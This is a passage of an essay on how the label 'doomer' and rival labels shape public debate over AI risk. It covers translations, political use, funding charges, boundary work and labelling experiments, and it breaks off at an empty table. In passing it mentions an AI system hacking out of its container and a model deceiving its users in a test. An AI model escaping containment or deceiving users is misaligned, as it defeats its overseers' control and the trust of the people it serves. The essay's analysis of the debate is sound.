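Guides from 2023 also tended to describe more camps than AFP did. Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) described several groups within the tech industry alone. ITPro Today warned, as AFP did not, that the groups were fluid and that insiders sometimes disagreed about basic definitions. But a handful of guides is too few to establish a trend towards two camps, and NPR's is evidence against one.

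### What happened to "doomer" in translation

Euronews published its guide in thirteen languages. Eight of the translations have web addresses in the local language, and five of those eight kept the English word "doomer".

| Edition | Words for the two camps | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | "doomers", "boosters" | English words, in quotation marks in the headline |
| German, Italian | doomer(s), booster(s) | English words |
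| Polish, Hungarian | doomerzy and boosterzy; doomerek and boosterek | English words with local plural endings |
| French | alarmistes, partisans | Alarmists, supporters |
| Portuguese | céticos, entusiastas | Sceptics, enthusiasts |
| Turkish | felaketçiler, hız yanlıları | Catastrophists, supporters of speed |

The French headline of Euronews' *Les alarmistes face aux partisans* (2026) implies that the fears are excessive, since an alarmist is someone who raises more alarm than the facts justify. "Doomer" is often hostile too, but a person can call himself a doomer and mean only that he expects the worst, while hardly anyone would call himself an alarmist to mean that.

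Euronews' *Céticos vs entusiastas* (2026) changes the meaning more. It puts Amodei among the "sceptics", but he expects AI to become extremely powerful, and in English an "AI sceptic" is often someone who thinks the technology is overrated. The label makes some sense if it means doubting that AI will be good for people. But if the question is whether AI endangers humanity, as the rest of the headline implies, Huang is the sceptic, so a reader could easily get the two sides backwards.

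The Turkish wording turns "boosters", people who talk AI up, into "supporters of speed", people who favour a policy. This brings the term close to "accelerationist". Even when a translation kept the labels, it could change the claims around them. Euronews' *'Doomers' contra 'boosters'* (2026) keeps both English words, but its summary says Amodei warned that AI could threaten humanity's future, while the English version refers to AI wiping humanity out.

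These differences may not have been deliberate. The Spanish, Portuguese and French versions appeared within three minutes of the English one, which suggests that Euronews used software or had the translations ready in advance. It is unknown whether readers in Lisbon and Madrid came away with different ideas of the dispute. The headlines show that "doomer" has no settled equivalent in several languages, so translators have to choose between words for fear, exaggeration and doubt.

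### Why several positions become two

A post on the forum LessWrong, *The “public debate” about AI is confusing for the general public*, offers an explanation of how a debate with several positions comes to look like one with two. It sorts the experts of 2023 into three clusters. "Doomers" worry most that AI will end the world, "boosters" that fear and regulation will stop AI from improving it, and "realists" that powerful people will use AI to harm everyone else. On most big questions, two of these clusters line up against the remaining one:

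- Does AI pose an existential threat? Doomers say yes, against realists and boosters.
- Is over-regulation a bigger danger than under-regulation? Boosters say yes, against doomers and realists.
- Will something like AGI probably arrive within five years? Realists say no, against doomers and boosters.

A yes-or-no question sorts three positions into two sides, and which positions end up together depends on the question. The post's example is the 2023 Munk Debate, which asked whether AI research and development poses an existential threat. Bengio and Tegmark argued that it does. LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued that it doesn't, but for reasons that were hard to reconcile. LeCun treated the dangers as engineering problems that people would solve on the way to great benefits. Mitchell doubted that AI could become an existential threat in the near term and wanted attention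 on job losses and disinformation. Someone who watched only that debate might have taken LeCun and Mitchell for allies, but according to the post, they would oppose each other in a debate about regulation.

The three clusters are still a simplification, because three yes-or-no questions allow eight combinations of answers and the clusters cover only three. Commenters on the post pointed to people it had missed. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind say that AI could be catastrophic and build it with enthusiasm. Bengio seems worried about both extinction and concentrated power. Another commenter noted that people who think AI is neither very promising nor very dangerous seldom join the argument, so descriptions of it rarely include them.

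The post's author accepted much of this and regretted not separating positions from people. Mitchell, for example, had said in an interview that existential risk was possible but a lower priority. The author also did not find a fair name for the third cluster, and had settled on "realist" only as the least bad option. A commenter objected that the word sounds like a verdict in the group's favour.

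Schneier and Sanders also count three factions, but different ones. They trace the divisions partly through vocabulary. One camp talks about safety, another about ethics or integrity, and others about security or economics. They say they agree with the reformers. The table compares where the three schemes put the same people.

| | AFP's guide, 2026 | Schneier and Sanders, 2023 | LessWrong post, 2023 |
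|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Doomer | Doomsayer | Doomer |
| Timnit Gebru | Not named | Reformer | Realist |
| Sam Altman | Cautious middle | Warrior | Unplaced at first, later perhaps a second kind of booster |
| Yann LeCun | Accelerationist | Not named | Booster |
| People who mainly fear China | No camp | Warriors | Realists |

The schemes classify Bengio the same way but differ on most other points. Each puts Altman in a different group. One calls people who fear that China will overtake the United States "warriors", while another groups them with Gebru because both worry about who will hold power. Adding a third camp therefore doesn't settle where people belong.

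The LessWrong post also speculates that a dispute with three sides seems like noise to people because they are used to political issues, such as abortion and gun control, that they see as having two sides. That would give journalists a reason to simplify, though neither the post nor the guides test whether readers find two camps easier to follow. Campaigns also have a reason to simplify, because once the question is "should AI slow down?", each side gains by treating everyone who gives the other answer as a single opponent.

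### "Doomer" in American politics

Sacks has been the most prominent user of "doomer" in Trump's circle. He is a venture capitalist, a co-host of the *All-In* podcast and Trump's former AI czar. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported in June that he was stepping back from day-to-day work at the White House, but in September he still co-chaired the president's council of science and technology advisers.

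Sacks was using the word before the September dispute. In June 2025, Struyk's *Trump AI czar hits back at ‘doomer cult’ and mass-unemployment fears* covered a speech for CNN in which Sacks rejected predictions that AI would push unemployment as high as 20%. "Doomer" already appeared alongside a worry about jobs rather than extinction. By November he was blaming a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for public dislike of AI. Roytburg's *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (2025), in *Fortune*, mockingly summed up the charge as a $1 billion plot. The phrase plays on "military-industrial complex" and portrays people who share a fear as a funded organization.

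After Coxon's thread, the accusations became more specific. Basu (2026) reported in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Sacks included former Biden officials in the complex, and that he and his co-hosts had suggested the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" tied to the coming elections and to competition from open-source AI. Sacks told CBS that the concern was "becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Hallas (2026) reported in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that Sacks then suggested Coxon's resignation had been "orchestrated".

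Sacks's policy views were less extreme than this language suggests. He said that Anthropic and OpenAI should make sure their products are safe and slow down on their own if they need to. He objected to an industry-wide slowdown and to companies asking for an antitrust exemption in return for safety, which he said felt like bargaining. He called transparency and auditing standards a good idea, provided the auditors were truly independent of the AI companies.

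He also agreed with Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, that AI companies should answer in court for unsafe products. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, pointed out that Europe had already chosen product liability, with strict rules due to start on 9 December. So the man AFP called an accelerationist was telling two companies to slow down and favoured a remedy the European Union had adopted. He and Amodei disagreed mainly about who should arrange a slowdown and on what terms, and the labels "doomer" and "accelerationist" don't describe either man's position on that.

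The words Basu quotes from Trump are "hoax" and "sick conspiracy". Trump blamed the Democrats for the panic and put fears about AI in the same category as the Russia investigation, climate change and his impeachments. CBS News' *Trump vows to form "AI Force"* reported that he called the idea of a superintelligence that threatens human existence a "hoax". The phrases "AI doomers" and "AI doomerism" are Basu's own, used without quotation marks as ordinary names for the people and ideas Trump was attacking. Basu probably meant no insult, but a reader who learned "doomer" from the article would have learned it as a reporter's normal term.

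Basu also calls Trump an accelerationist "from the start", while 404 Media had called him a "decel president". Platformer's 2026 column *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes officials reconsidering their relaxed view of AI after a new frontier model appeared. "Doomer" in that title means little more than taking a danger seriously. The columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

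Writers who repeat a label can reverse its meaning. SUGATA AI's *AI and the end of humanity?*, a blog post that appears to rework a CNN story from September, has a headline in which a Trump official says "OK, 'doomer'", a play on the dismissive phrase "OK boomer". But the post's text says the official adopted the mantle of the doomer, so anyone who relied on it would think the White House had joined the people it was mocking.

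By late September, Trump's allies were trying to make Amodei the symbol of AI "doomerism", according to Curi and Caputo (2026) in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*. Tying the word to one executive invites people to judge a broad worry by their opinion of him and his company, whose warnings some critics regard as self-interested.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, objected that calling people "doomers" dismisses concerns shared by the left and the right. The LessWrong post classes Marcus as a realist, so by its account he isn't defending his own camp. His claim that the concerns cross party lines is well supported. Sacks and Khan agree about liability, and Republicans and Democrats in Congress were both moving towards rules on transparency and audits. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, wrote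 in May that much of Trump's own movement favoured regulating AI.

Dismissal of the danger crosses party lines too. Johnston found a few commentators on the left who wrote off safety fears as industry hype. Marcus's objection leaves open whether the word causes people to ignore the concerns or is just convenient for people who have already decided to ignore them.

Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (2024) compared "AI safety" to "election integrity", which everyone claims to support while meaning different things by it. A politician can support "AI safety" and decide later what it means. "Doomer" is more useful for attacking opponents, because it lets a speaker reject a proposal for audits by associating it with the end of the world.

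### Who pays to spread the labels

Each side says money explains the other's message. Johnston makes the case against critics of AI safety in the online publication *Model Republic*. He founded the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, and his sympathies are clear. He describes the public reaction to Coxon's thread as a cascade of support for AI safety and calls the motives of many critics "less-than-pure".

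Johnston used keyword searches and AI tools to collect over 10,000 posts from X and identify dozens of accounts attacking AI safety advocates. He sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left" and arguing that existing liability law makes regulation unnecessary. All nine had been around for a long time and spiked after Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay.

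Many of the busiest accounts belonged to people or groups with a stake in the outcome. They included the White House, the *All-In* podcast, Andreessen's venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, and Alliance For The Future, which campaigns against regulation. Two political groups with industry ties, Leading The Future and Innovation Council Action, were also among them. The White House reposted a Pentagon account's call for "Americanism, not effective altruism". Johnston also reports that commentators with no known links to the industry posted heavily, which somewhat weakens his thesis.

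He has documented who posted, what they posted and when. He infers that the posts were part of a coordinated campaign, though he words this cautiously, writing that "various signs suggest" an industry push. The timing is weak evidence of coordination, because a thread with 173 million views would provoke many people at once. Suppose that one in fifty of these accounts' posts about AI attacked safety advocates before 8 September. If the accounts then posted ten times as much about AI because so many people were discussing Coxon, the same proportion would produce ten times as many attacks without any coordination.

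Johnston looked for accounts that promoted the attacks and then examined their connections. This method can show that industry figures were prominent among the attackers, but not that they caused the backlash or that critics of AI safety have more financial ties than its supporters. To compare the two sides' ties, he would have to run the same search on people who praised Coxon and count how many work for AI safety groups or take money from their funders.

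Sacks, who makes the opposing charge, also has a stake. He invests in technology companies, advises the president and co-hosts one of the podcasts that Johnston names. The funding part of his charge has a factual basis. Johnston concedes that many well-funded groups are trying to warn the public about AI, and says they deserve scepticism. The claim that this network "orchestrated" a resignation is much larger, and the existence of rich donors doesn't prove it. It would need evidence such as messages or payments from before 8 September.

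Versions of the charge are also hard to reconcile. In Sacks's account of the "Doomer Industrial Complex", activists and former officials turn the public against AI. AFP reports that accelerationists call doomers a front for companies that want regulation to crush their rivals. Trump wondered why chief executives would ask for rules that could cripple their own businesses. Donors and companies could both be promoting the warnings for different reasons, but that would mean at least two campaigns, and evidence of one wouldn't prove the other existed.

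According to AFP, Andreessen and his allies lavishly fund political action committees that donate to Republicans and Democrats who promote AI growth. AFP also reports that Anthropic is leading an effort to match them. However, political action committees can help elect candidates without using labels such as "doomer".

Money could affect the labels without having created them, since "doomer" was in use long before this dispute. Funded groups that wanted a hostile name in September 2026 could adopt one that volunteers had already tried out. Paid promotion would bring it to more people, and those who then repeated it might be unpaid and sincere.

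## How labels are used to decide who counts as an expert

Labels such as "doomer" and "denier" can also disqualify people. People who dismiss a scientist's warning as doomerism can avoid checking the reasoning behind it. Sociologists call this boundary work, a term Gieryn (1983) introduced in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*. Gieryn studied how scientists describe science in public when they want money, authority or freedom. Philosophers had long looked instead for the feature that separates science from everything else, such as Karl Popper's rule that a scientific theory must be open to refutation.

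### Three historical cases

The Victorian physicist John Tyndall lectured at the Royal Institution in London when British scientists had few jobs and little public money. Churches and engineers made both harder to get. The churches had great influence over education and claimed authority over natural events, and engineers had built steam engines and telegraphs apparently without scientists' help.

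When Tyndall argued against the clergy, he described science as practical and empirical. He backed a proposal to have the nation pray for one hospital's patients and to compare death rates before and after, though nobody ran the experiment. When he argued against the engineers, he described science as theoretical and noble, and said that mechanics only wanted to make money. He chose whichever description helped against the rival he was facing. Gieryn doesn't accuse him of lying, because science is both practical and theoretical.

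In Edinburgh in the early 1800s, anatomists fought the phrenologists, who claimed to read a person's character from bumps on the skull. George Combe, the leading phrenologist, claimed that the cerebellum controlled sexual appetite and was larger in men. The philosopher William Hamilton tested this claim and found that the cerebellum was larger in women. Combe answered that phrenology was an "estimative" science, not an exact one. Hamilton also challenged Combe to name one practical anatomist who would stake his reputation on phrenology. Combe replied that the experts had already made up their minds, and told his audiences to observe nature for themselves.

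Edinburgh University denied Combe its chair of logic, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science wouldn't let him form a phrenology section. Hamilton's measurements were evidence against phrenology, but his demand for a respectable supporter was a separate argument about Combe's standing. A true theory could have failed to meet that demand if it was new enough.

The last case is from 1982, when the Reagan administration feared that the Soviet military was exploiting published American research. The Defense Department had blocked about 150 of the 626 papers due at an engineering conference in San Diego. A panel of the National Academy of Sciences replied that universities did "basic" research, which contributed very little to the leak, and blamed espionage and equipment sales. But when the panel hinted that scientists needed more funding, it stressed how much basic research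 contributed to military technology.

Gieryn identifies three aims in these cases. Tyndall wanted to expand scientists' authority into areas that others claimed. The anatomists wanted to expel rivals, and people often do this by labelling them "pseudo" or "amateur". The academy's panel wanted to protect scientists' autonomy by blaming outsiders for the harm that resulted from scientific work.

### Expanding authority over AI risk

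Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has tried to shift authority over AI risk from the people who build AI to the people who study its dangers. In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), he calls most AI researchers the "wrong experts". He argues that someone who knows everything about cement doesn't necessarily know where to put a building's emergency exits.

The analogy has some force, and Field's survey, which found the least concern among experts who knew least about AI safety, is consistent with it. But the rule also applies to people who agree with him. He lists neural networks among the specialities that don't make someone an expert on safety, and Hinton and Bengio are best known for their work on neural networks. Under his rule, that work doesn't qualify them to alarm the public any more than LeCun's qualifies him to reassure it. Any special authority they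 have must come from what they have since learned about the risk.

People who work on AI ethics have sought authority in a different way. *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (2024) draws on 75 interviews with researchers, developers and activists at a time when outsiders were attacking AI ethics as an obstacle to progress. It found that ethics work gained some legitimacy when it relied on automation and numbers, but not when it relied on people's lived experience. On this account, a researcher who measures a hiring program's error rate is more likely to count as an expert than an applicant the program wrongly rejected.

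The definition of "safety" also affects whose expertise is relevant. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares a 2022 White House blueprint, which treated discrimination as a safety problem, with a California bill about mass casualties and very large financial losses. Someone who studies discrimination in welfare systems is an obvious adviser on the blueprint, but less so on the bill.

### Expelling rivals

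In 2009 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence reviewed fears that people might lose control of AI. Yampolskiy quotes the panel's scepticism about the "radical views expressed by futurists and science-fiction authors". This wording cast people with these fears as outsiders to science by naming their occupations. Yampolskiy also lists a common objection that AI safety researchers are "non-coders" who don't build AI systems and so can't judge them. That objection has become hard to defend now that Hinton, Amodei and Coxon, who have all worked on such systems, give similar warnings.

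Some critics still class the warnings as science fiction. Butterick (2026), in *Big AI to humanity*, calls stories of rogue machines the "Skynet fallacy", after the computer network in the *Terminator* films. Butterick is a programmer and a lawyer who represents plaintiffs in eight copyright cases against AI companies. He accepts that an AI system could plausibly hack its way out of its container, and expects a catastrophe to come from badly aligned AI rather than from a malignant machine. He objects that frightening scenarios don't help anyone find realistic policies, which is an argument about their usefulness more than their truth.

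Others class the warnings as ideology. Byrne (2026), in *Who Aligns the Aligners?*, presents a post by Yudkowsky as a demand for "immediate global techno-communism". In the post Byrne reproduces, Yudkowsky asks for avoiding death from AI to become "a bipartisan project". Yudkowsky does want governments to stop AI research, so Byrne has a real policy to object to, but "communism" describes it badly and makes a request for support from both parties look partisan. Byrne also writes that there is no evidence AI will destroy humanity. People can dispute that claim with evidence, which they can't do with the label.

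Yampolskiy uses the term "AI risk denier" to exclude his opponents from the ranks of experts. He writes that he first used the term in a 2015 paper, and he models it on climate change denial. He defines AI risk denial as denial, dismissal or unwarranted doubt that contradicts "the scientific consensus on AI risk". As evidence of that consensus, he cites open letters, industry coalitions and the agreement of the AI safety community.

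This evidence is much weaker than the evidence for climate change, which scientists can measure. It is also partly circular, because people who think the risk is serious are more likely to join the AI safety community. Yampolskiy grants that nobody can yet test a superintelligent system, so he calls doubts about future AI "skepticism" and reserves "pure denialism" for dismissing the risks of existing systems. But elsewhere he says that people can deny a risk implicitly, by accepting the science but failing to act on it. Read literally, that could make Amodei a denier, even though AFP called him a doomer.

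Other unqualified doubters in his paper include web developers, psychologists, "professional atheists" and people who haven't read the literature. Whether someone has read the literature is at least relevant and possible to check. He describes sceptics as smart and ethical, and lists many insults they have used against his side, such as "fearmongers", "luddite" and "AI weenies".

A later survey, *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), separates deniers from sceptics more carefully. It uses "deniers" for people who dismiss the danger and "sceptics" for people who accept some risk but doubt its extent. Yet it sorts all the doubts by "the type of mistaken thinking involved". It answers many of the arguments, but it classifies the doubts as mistakes in advance, even those of people given the more respectful label "sceptic".

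### Protecting autonomy

AI companies make a version of the argument that the academy's panel made in 1982. *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, a December 2025 Transformer article by the journalist Celia Ford, calls it "safety-washing". Company leaders warn that powerful AI could be catastrophic, then say that they are the responsible people and must build it before irresponsible people do. On this argument, the danger comes from outsiders, so the insiders should carry on. This is a critic's paraphrase, and it fits some companies better than others.

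The left-wing journalist David Sirota (2026) made a similar accusation in September, writing that "tech oligarchs" want people to believe that governments can't control AI and must defer to the companies. Amodei's request that month for an antitrust exemption only partly fits this pattern, because he wanted the government's permission to go slower, while professions defending their autonomy usually want freedom to do more.

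### How the AI safety community produces experts

Communities also decide who counts as an expert through everyday matters such as training, jobs and prizes. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied this process in a 2024 *First Monday* paper, *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. According to an announcement for a talk by Ahmed (UC Santa Cruz, 2025), one of her questions is how speculation about AGI turned from a niche thought experiment into something that policymakers treat as inevitable.

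Ahmed and colleagues argue that effective altruists, longtermists and people who study existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community" with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They open with an imaginary computer science student who joins a club, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and follows online forums. The student takes a job building language models to reduce existential risk, and reads safety papers on the same forums in the evening. Eventually the student realizes that this community is also shaping what companies, universities and governments think about AI.

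The study describes four channels that sustain the community:

- Online community-building, through web forums and career advice, brings people in and directs them to jobs.
- Forecasting produces estimates of when advanced AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be.
- Research papers turn the community's concerns into technical problems.
- Prize competitions pay people to work on questions that the community's funders choose.

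In 2022 the Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, estimated a 15% chance that loss of control would cause an existential catastrophe if people developed AGI by 2070. It held a contest offering $500,000 for analysis that moved its estimate down to 7% or up to 35%. The fund was therefore willing to pay people to argue that it was too worried, which a closed community might not do. But it also chose the question and judged the answers. *Is AI forecasting a waste of effort on the margin?*, which came from within the community, objected that the contest might draw people away from finding solutions and into making predictions.

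According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), an ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues found close-knit networks, shared jargon and heavy reliance on trust and reputation. Ahmed and colleagues also found that a fairly small group had a great deal of influence on policy, and saw a danger that everyone would end up thinking alike. The 2026 paper criticizes the study for setting no standards for good research, and proposes a code that would require researchers to document their methods and share their work publicly so that outsiders could challenge it.

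A greater limitation is that Ahmed and colleagues deliberately studied only one community in depth. Particle physicists and AI ethics researchers also have jargon, reputations and favourite funders, so the study can't show that AI safety is unusually closed. Measuring how separately safety and ethics researchers publish requires network data.

The study appeared in a special issue on AI and power. According to Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, the issue's editors wrote that the "power, wealth, and ideology" of a few industrialists seemed to limit what computer scientists could publish. This is also boundary work, because it suggests that mainstream computer science isn't independent enough to judge the AI industry.

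Transformer reported that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, had put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. The magazine also reported that many researchers publish on LessWrong or the more selective AI Alignment Forum instead of in journals. To join the Alignment Forum, a researcher must earn "significant trust" from existing members, and working on alignment professionally isn't enough. Publishing this way means fewer strangers check the work, but it is faster. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the safety organization Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier "is like three years in the rest of the world".

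Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (April 2026), also by Ford, extends the criticism from research to politics. It argues that the field relied for years on private meetings with officials and executives and left the public to lobbyists and populists. Some insiders agree. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) collected interviews from March 2023 to February 2024 that included a question about the community's mistakes. According to Transformer, the 17 experts complained most about insularity and overly theoretical arguments. One of them, Daniel Filan, said that if people very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong".

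The commentator Anton Leicht told Ford that he opposes building a mass movement. He thinks the field's best assets are its expert credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run popular campaign could ruin both. This tactical worry is reasonable, but it gives the field a reason to avoid involving non-experts.

Readers of the 2025 article told Transformer that it was a few years out of date. They said that training programmes now recruit well beyond effective altruism, that most scholars at MATS, a large programme, publish at mainstream conferences, and that Britain's AI Security Institute had made a big push to involve traditional academics. One asked whether universities would look any better in a fair comparison. Neither the article nor the replies include a measure of insularity, so they don't show whether it has fallen.

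### The charge that company warnings are self-interested

Critics also disqualify speakers by pointing to what they might gain. The simplest version of this charge is that AI companies talk about extinction to get attention, because a product that could kill everyone must be powerful enough to be worth buying. If that worked well, other technology companies would have reason to do the same, but the heads of Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia have mostly played down the danger. The warnings may also put people off. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* observes that the public increasingly believes company heads about what is coming "and is appalled by the implications".

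The more popular version is regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the officials meant to regulate it. In *Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, 2026), the conservative columnist Erick Erickson cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which in 40 years never approved a new major American airline. With AI, the charge usually concerns an earlier stage, when companies ask for rules that would favour them. The Patriot Post, which also ran the column, highlighted Erickson's demand that AI companies stop asking for a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel".

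People with very different politics make this charge. In *Mollie Hemingway*, LaChance (2026) quotes the conservative journalist as saying that the people behind the alarm want "control for a post-Trump environment", including over speech. From the left, Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls Trump a fool for rejecting regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. In academic language, De and colleagues (2026) describe safety as becoming a "strategic discourse" shaped by those with the resources to steer public understanding. *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026), in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, addresses effects rather than motives, arguing that fear of superintelligence leads to decisions that make AI less transparent and concentrate it in fewer hands.

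As a reason to ignore the warnings, the capture charge needs five steps:

1. The heads of AI companies say that AI could be catastrophic.
2. The rules they ask for would hurt their rivals more than themselves.
3. They give the warnings in order to get those rules.
4. Therefore they don't believe the warnings.
5. Therefore the danger is small.

Several of them do give such warnings. Whether the rules would help them depends on what the rules require and whom they cover. A $5 million audit is trivial for a company with billions in revenue but could bankrupt a start-up, while a rule that covers only the most expensive models would mainly burden the leading companies. The antitrust exemption is the most suspect, because competitors allowed to agree on how fast to work could also agree on things that benefit only themselves.

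Even if the rules would help the companies, that doesn't show why their leaders give the warnings, because people can sincerely believe something that is good for business. The size of the danger also doesn't depend on what any executive believes. A warning can be true even when the person giving it profits from it, as when a roofer tells a homeowner about a leak. Noah and Sirota accept the suspicion about motives but don't conclude that AI is harmless, and both want the government to control it.

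Scott Alexander replied to the charge in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (15 October 2026). He is a blogger who helped write "AI 2027", so he has a side in this dispute. He argues that experts outside the AI companies are just as worried, that company leaders were worried before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be incredibly dumb.

For the first point, he cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Over half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and 72% wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority. He adds that Hinton left Google to warn people, and that Coxon and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, left their companies though they risked losing a lot of money. LeCun,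 who isn't worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

This is good evidence that the fear isn't just a corporate invention. It is weaker support for Alexander's further claim that people at AI companies are no more likely than anyone else to raise the alarm, because he doesn't compare the rates in the two groups. The survey question also covered more than extinction, and most respondents would be the wrong experts by Yampolskiy's standard. Yampolskiy and Alexander are both worried about AI, but Yampolskiy discounts the opinions of ordinary AI researchers and Alexander relies on them. Tyndall similarly described science in whichever way suited the occasion.

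The history of Amodei's views is hard to reconcile with the claim that he invented the idea of cooperation between AI companies to protect Anthropic's current position. In October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he didn't work in technology, he debated strategy for dealing with superintelligence with Yudkowsky and others. The record of that conversation is 62 pages long. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he feared a race in which companies neglected safety, and hoped they could learn to cooperate. He made a similar proposal in September 2026.

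Alexander calls the corporate-plot stories "clearly false", which is fair if the alleged plot is that companies made up a danger they don't believe in. His evidence doesn't rule out a milder version, in which leaders who sincerely fear AI also prefer the remedies that cost their own companies least. Gieryn similarly thought it too cynical to treat scientists' public statements as illusions made up to serve their interests, and naive to forget that scientists were also competing for money and power.

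People who deny the risk can have a financial motive too. Yampolskiy argues that AI researchers and executives have a financial reason to deny it, just as tobacco companies had one to deny that cigarettes caused cancer. If critics can attribute both warnings and denials to greed, greed alone is little help in deciding which to believe.

### How much a speaker's interest should count

Readers can discount a warning more exactly by using a likelihood ratio. This is the probability that the speaker would give the warning if the risk were high, divided by the probability that they would if it were low. Readers then multiply their earlier odds of high risk by this ratio to get the new odds.

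Suppose an executive who gains from alarm would warn with probability 0.9 if the risk were high and 0.8 if it were low. The warning is then 1.125 times as likely if the risk is high, so a listener who started with a 20% chance that the risk is high (odds of 1 to 4) should move to only about 22%. If a researcher who would lose money by speaking out would warn with probability 0.9 if the risk were high and 0.3 if it were low, the researcher's warning is three times as likely if the risk is high, and the same listener should move from 20% to about 43%.

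An interest therefore matters when it makes a person likely to give the warning even if the risk is low. The numbers are invented, and in practice people argue about what these probabilities are. Amodei made his 2013 statements before he had a company to protect, which makes the lower figure more plausible for him. The same calculation applies to reassurance. Huang sells the chips that AI companies need, so he would probably call the warnings nonsense whether or not they were, and a listener should give his dismissal very little weight.

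Several warnings are stronger evidence than one only to the extent that they are independent. Ten independent warnings, each with a ratio of 1.125, would combine to give about 3.2 to 1. If ten people read the same forum posts, take money from the same funder and learn the arguments from one another, their agreement is weaker evidence than that, which is why the insularity that Ahmed and Ford describe would matter.

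Listeners need these discounts mainly when they have to take someone's word for something. A speaker's motive can't refute an argument that people can check. If Anthropic publishes a test in which a model deceives its users, outside researchers can repeat the test, and the result won't depend on what Anthropic hoped to gain. If the company instead describes the abilities of a model that nobody else may use, its stake in the claim is a good reason for caution.

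## Experiments on how labels change the judgement of speakers and claims

For the word "doomer" to make a listener reject a warning about AI, the listener would normally have to take the noun to describe what kind of person the speaker is, trust the speaker less, and then believe the warning less. Psychologists and political scientists have tested parts of this chain in experiments about carrot-eaters, foot powder and a made-up Canadian scandal. None of these experiments randomized "doomer", "AI safety" or "effective altruist", so applying their results to those words is an inference.

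### From a noun to a fixed trait

Gelman and Heyman (1999), in *Carrot-Eaters and Creature-Believers*, told 115 children aged five and seven about imaginary people with unusual habits. One of them, Rose, ate a lot of carrots. Half the children heard "She is a carrot-eater", and the other half heard "She eats carrots whenever she can". Children who heard the noun thought the habit more likely to last and to show up in other situations. If anything, "whenever she can" suggests a stronger habit, so the noun itself probably caused the difference.

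This result supports the complaint that "I'm a doomer" presents a belief as a trait. But the participants were children, few people have strong feelings about carrots, and the experiment didn't test whether the noun made Rose seem less trustworthy. Psychologists also disagree about how young children understand such labels. *Carrot Eaters or Moving Heads* describes a rival theory in which children at first treat a label as just another feature of a thing, like its colour, and may come to treat it as marking a category only as they grow up.

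Later experiments mostly tested generic statements, which describe a whole category ("Girls like pink") rather than particular people. *How generic language shapes the development of social thought* (Rhodes, Gelman and Leslie, 2025) reviews this work. In a typical experiment, participants look at pictures of an invented group called Zarpies, each of whom does something odd. Some participants hear "Zarpies love to eat flowers", others hear "This Zarpie loves to eat flowers", and others hear "This one loves to eat flowers".

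People who heard the generic version were more likely to think that Zarpies are born loving flowers, that most Zarpies share the habit and that a Zarpie couldn't prefer crackers. The effect appeared in adults and in children aged four to nine, and lasted at least several days.

"This Zarpie" also contains the noun, but it had less effect than the generic sentence. If AI labels work the same way, calling one researcher a doomer may suggest a fixed type of person less strongly than a sentence such as "Doomers hate progress". Friendly generic statements might have the same effect as hostile ones. Rhodes and colleagues cite a study in which parents who used more generic statements about gender had children with more rigid ideas about it, even when the statements contradicted stereotypes (for example, "Girls play football"). That study was correlational, but experiments with Zarpies suggest the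 same thing. A defender who writes "Doomers are thoughtful people" could therefore strengthen the idea that doomers are a distinct kind of person.

Adults are harder to influence in this way. They tended to see a group's features as inborn after hearing generic statements about biology, but not after hearing ones about social customs. They can also understand a generic statement as a description of people's circumstances, though this often isn't their first guess. Most adults presumably know that nobody is born a doomer. The more plausible risk is that they will see doomers as a united group who all think alike, even though the label covers both Amodei and Yudkowsky.

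In *Linguistic stereotyping in natural language*, Beukeboom (2025) reviews evidence that naming a group with a noun makes it seem more unified. He also describes a scale of abstraction that runs from "A hits B" through "A hurts B" and "A hates B" to "A is aggressive". With each step, the description covers more of A's supposed character and less of what a witness could check. A similar scale for AI might run from "She signed the 2023 letter" through "She fears AI" to "She is an alarmist". Beukeboom cautions that most researchers have tested single features of language in sentences they wrote themselves, and that few have studied how people talk in everyday life.

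### The dispute over "be a voter"

The best-known claim that a noun can change people's behaviour comes from research on elections. In 2011 Christopher Bryan and colleagues reported that more people voted after answering survey questions about being "a voter" than after answering ones about "voting". They reasoned that the noun offered people an identity they would like to have. The table shows their results and three attempts to repeat them.

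| Elections | People in the study | Turnout with the noun compared with the verb |
|---|---|---|
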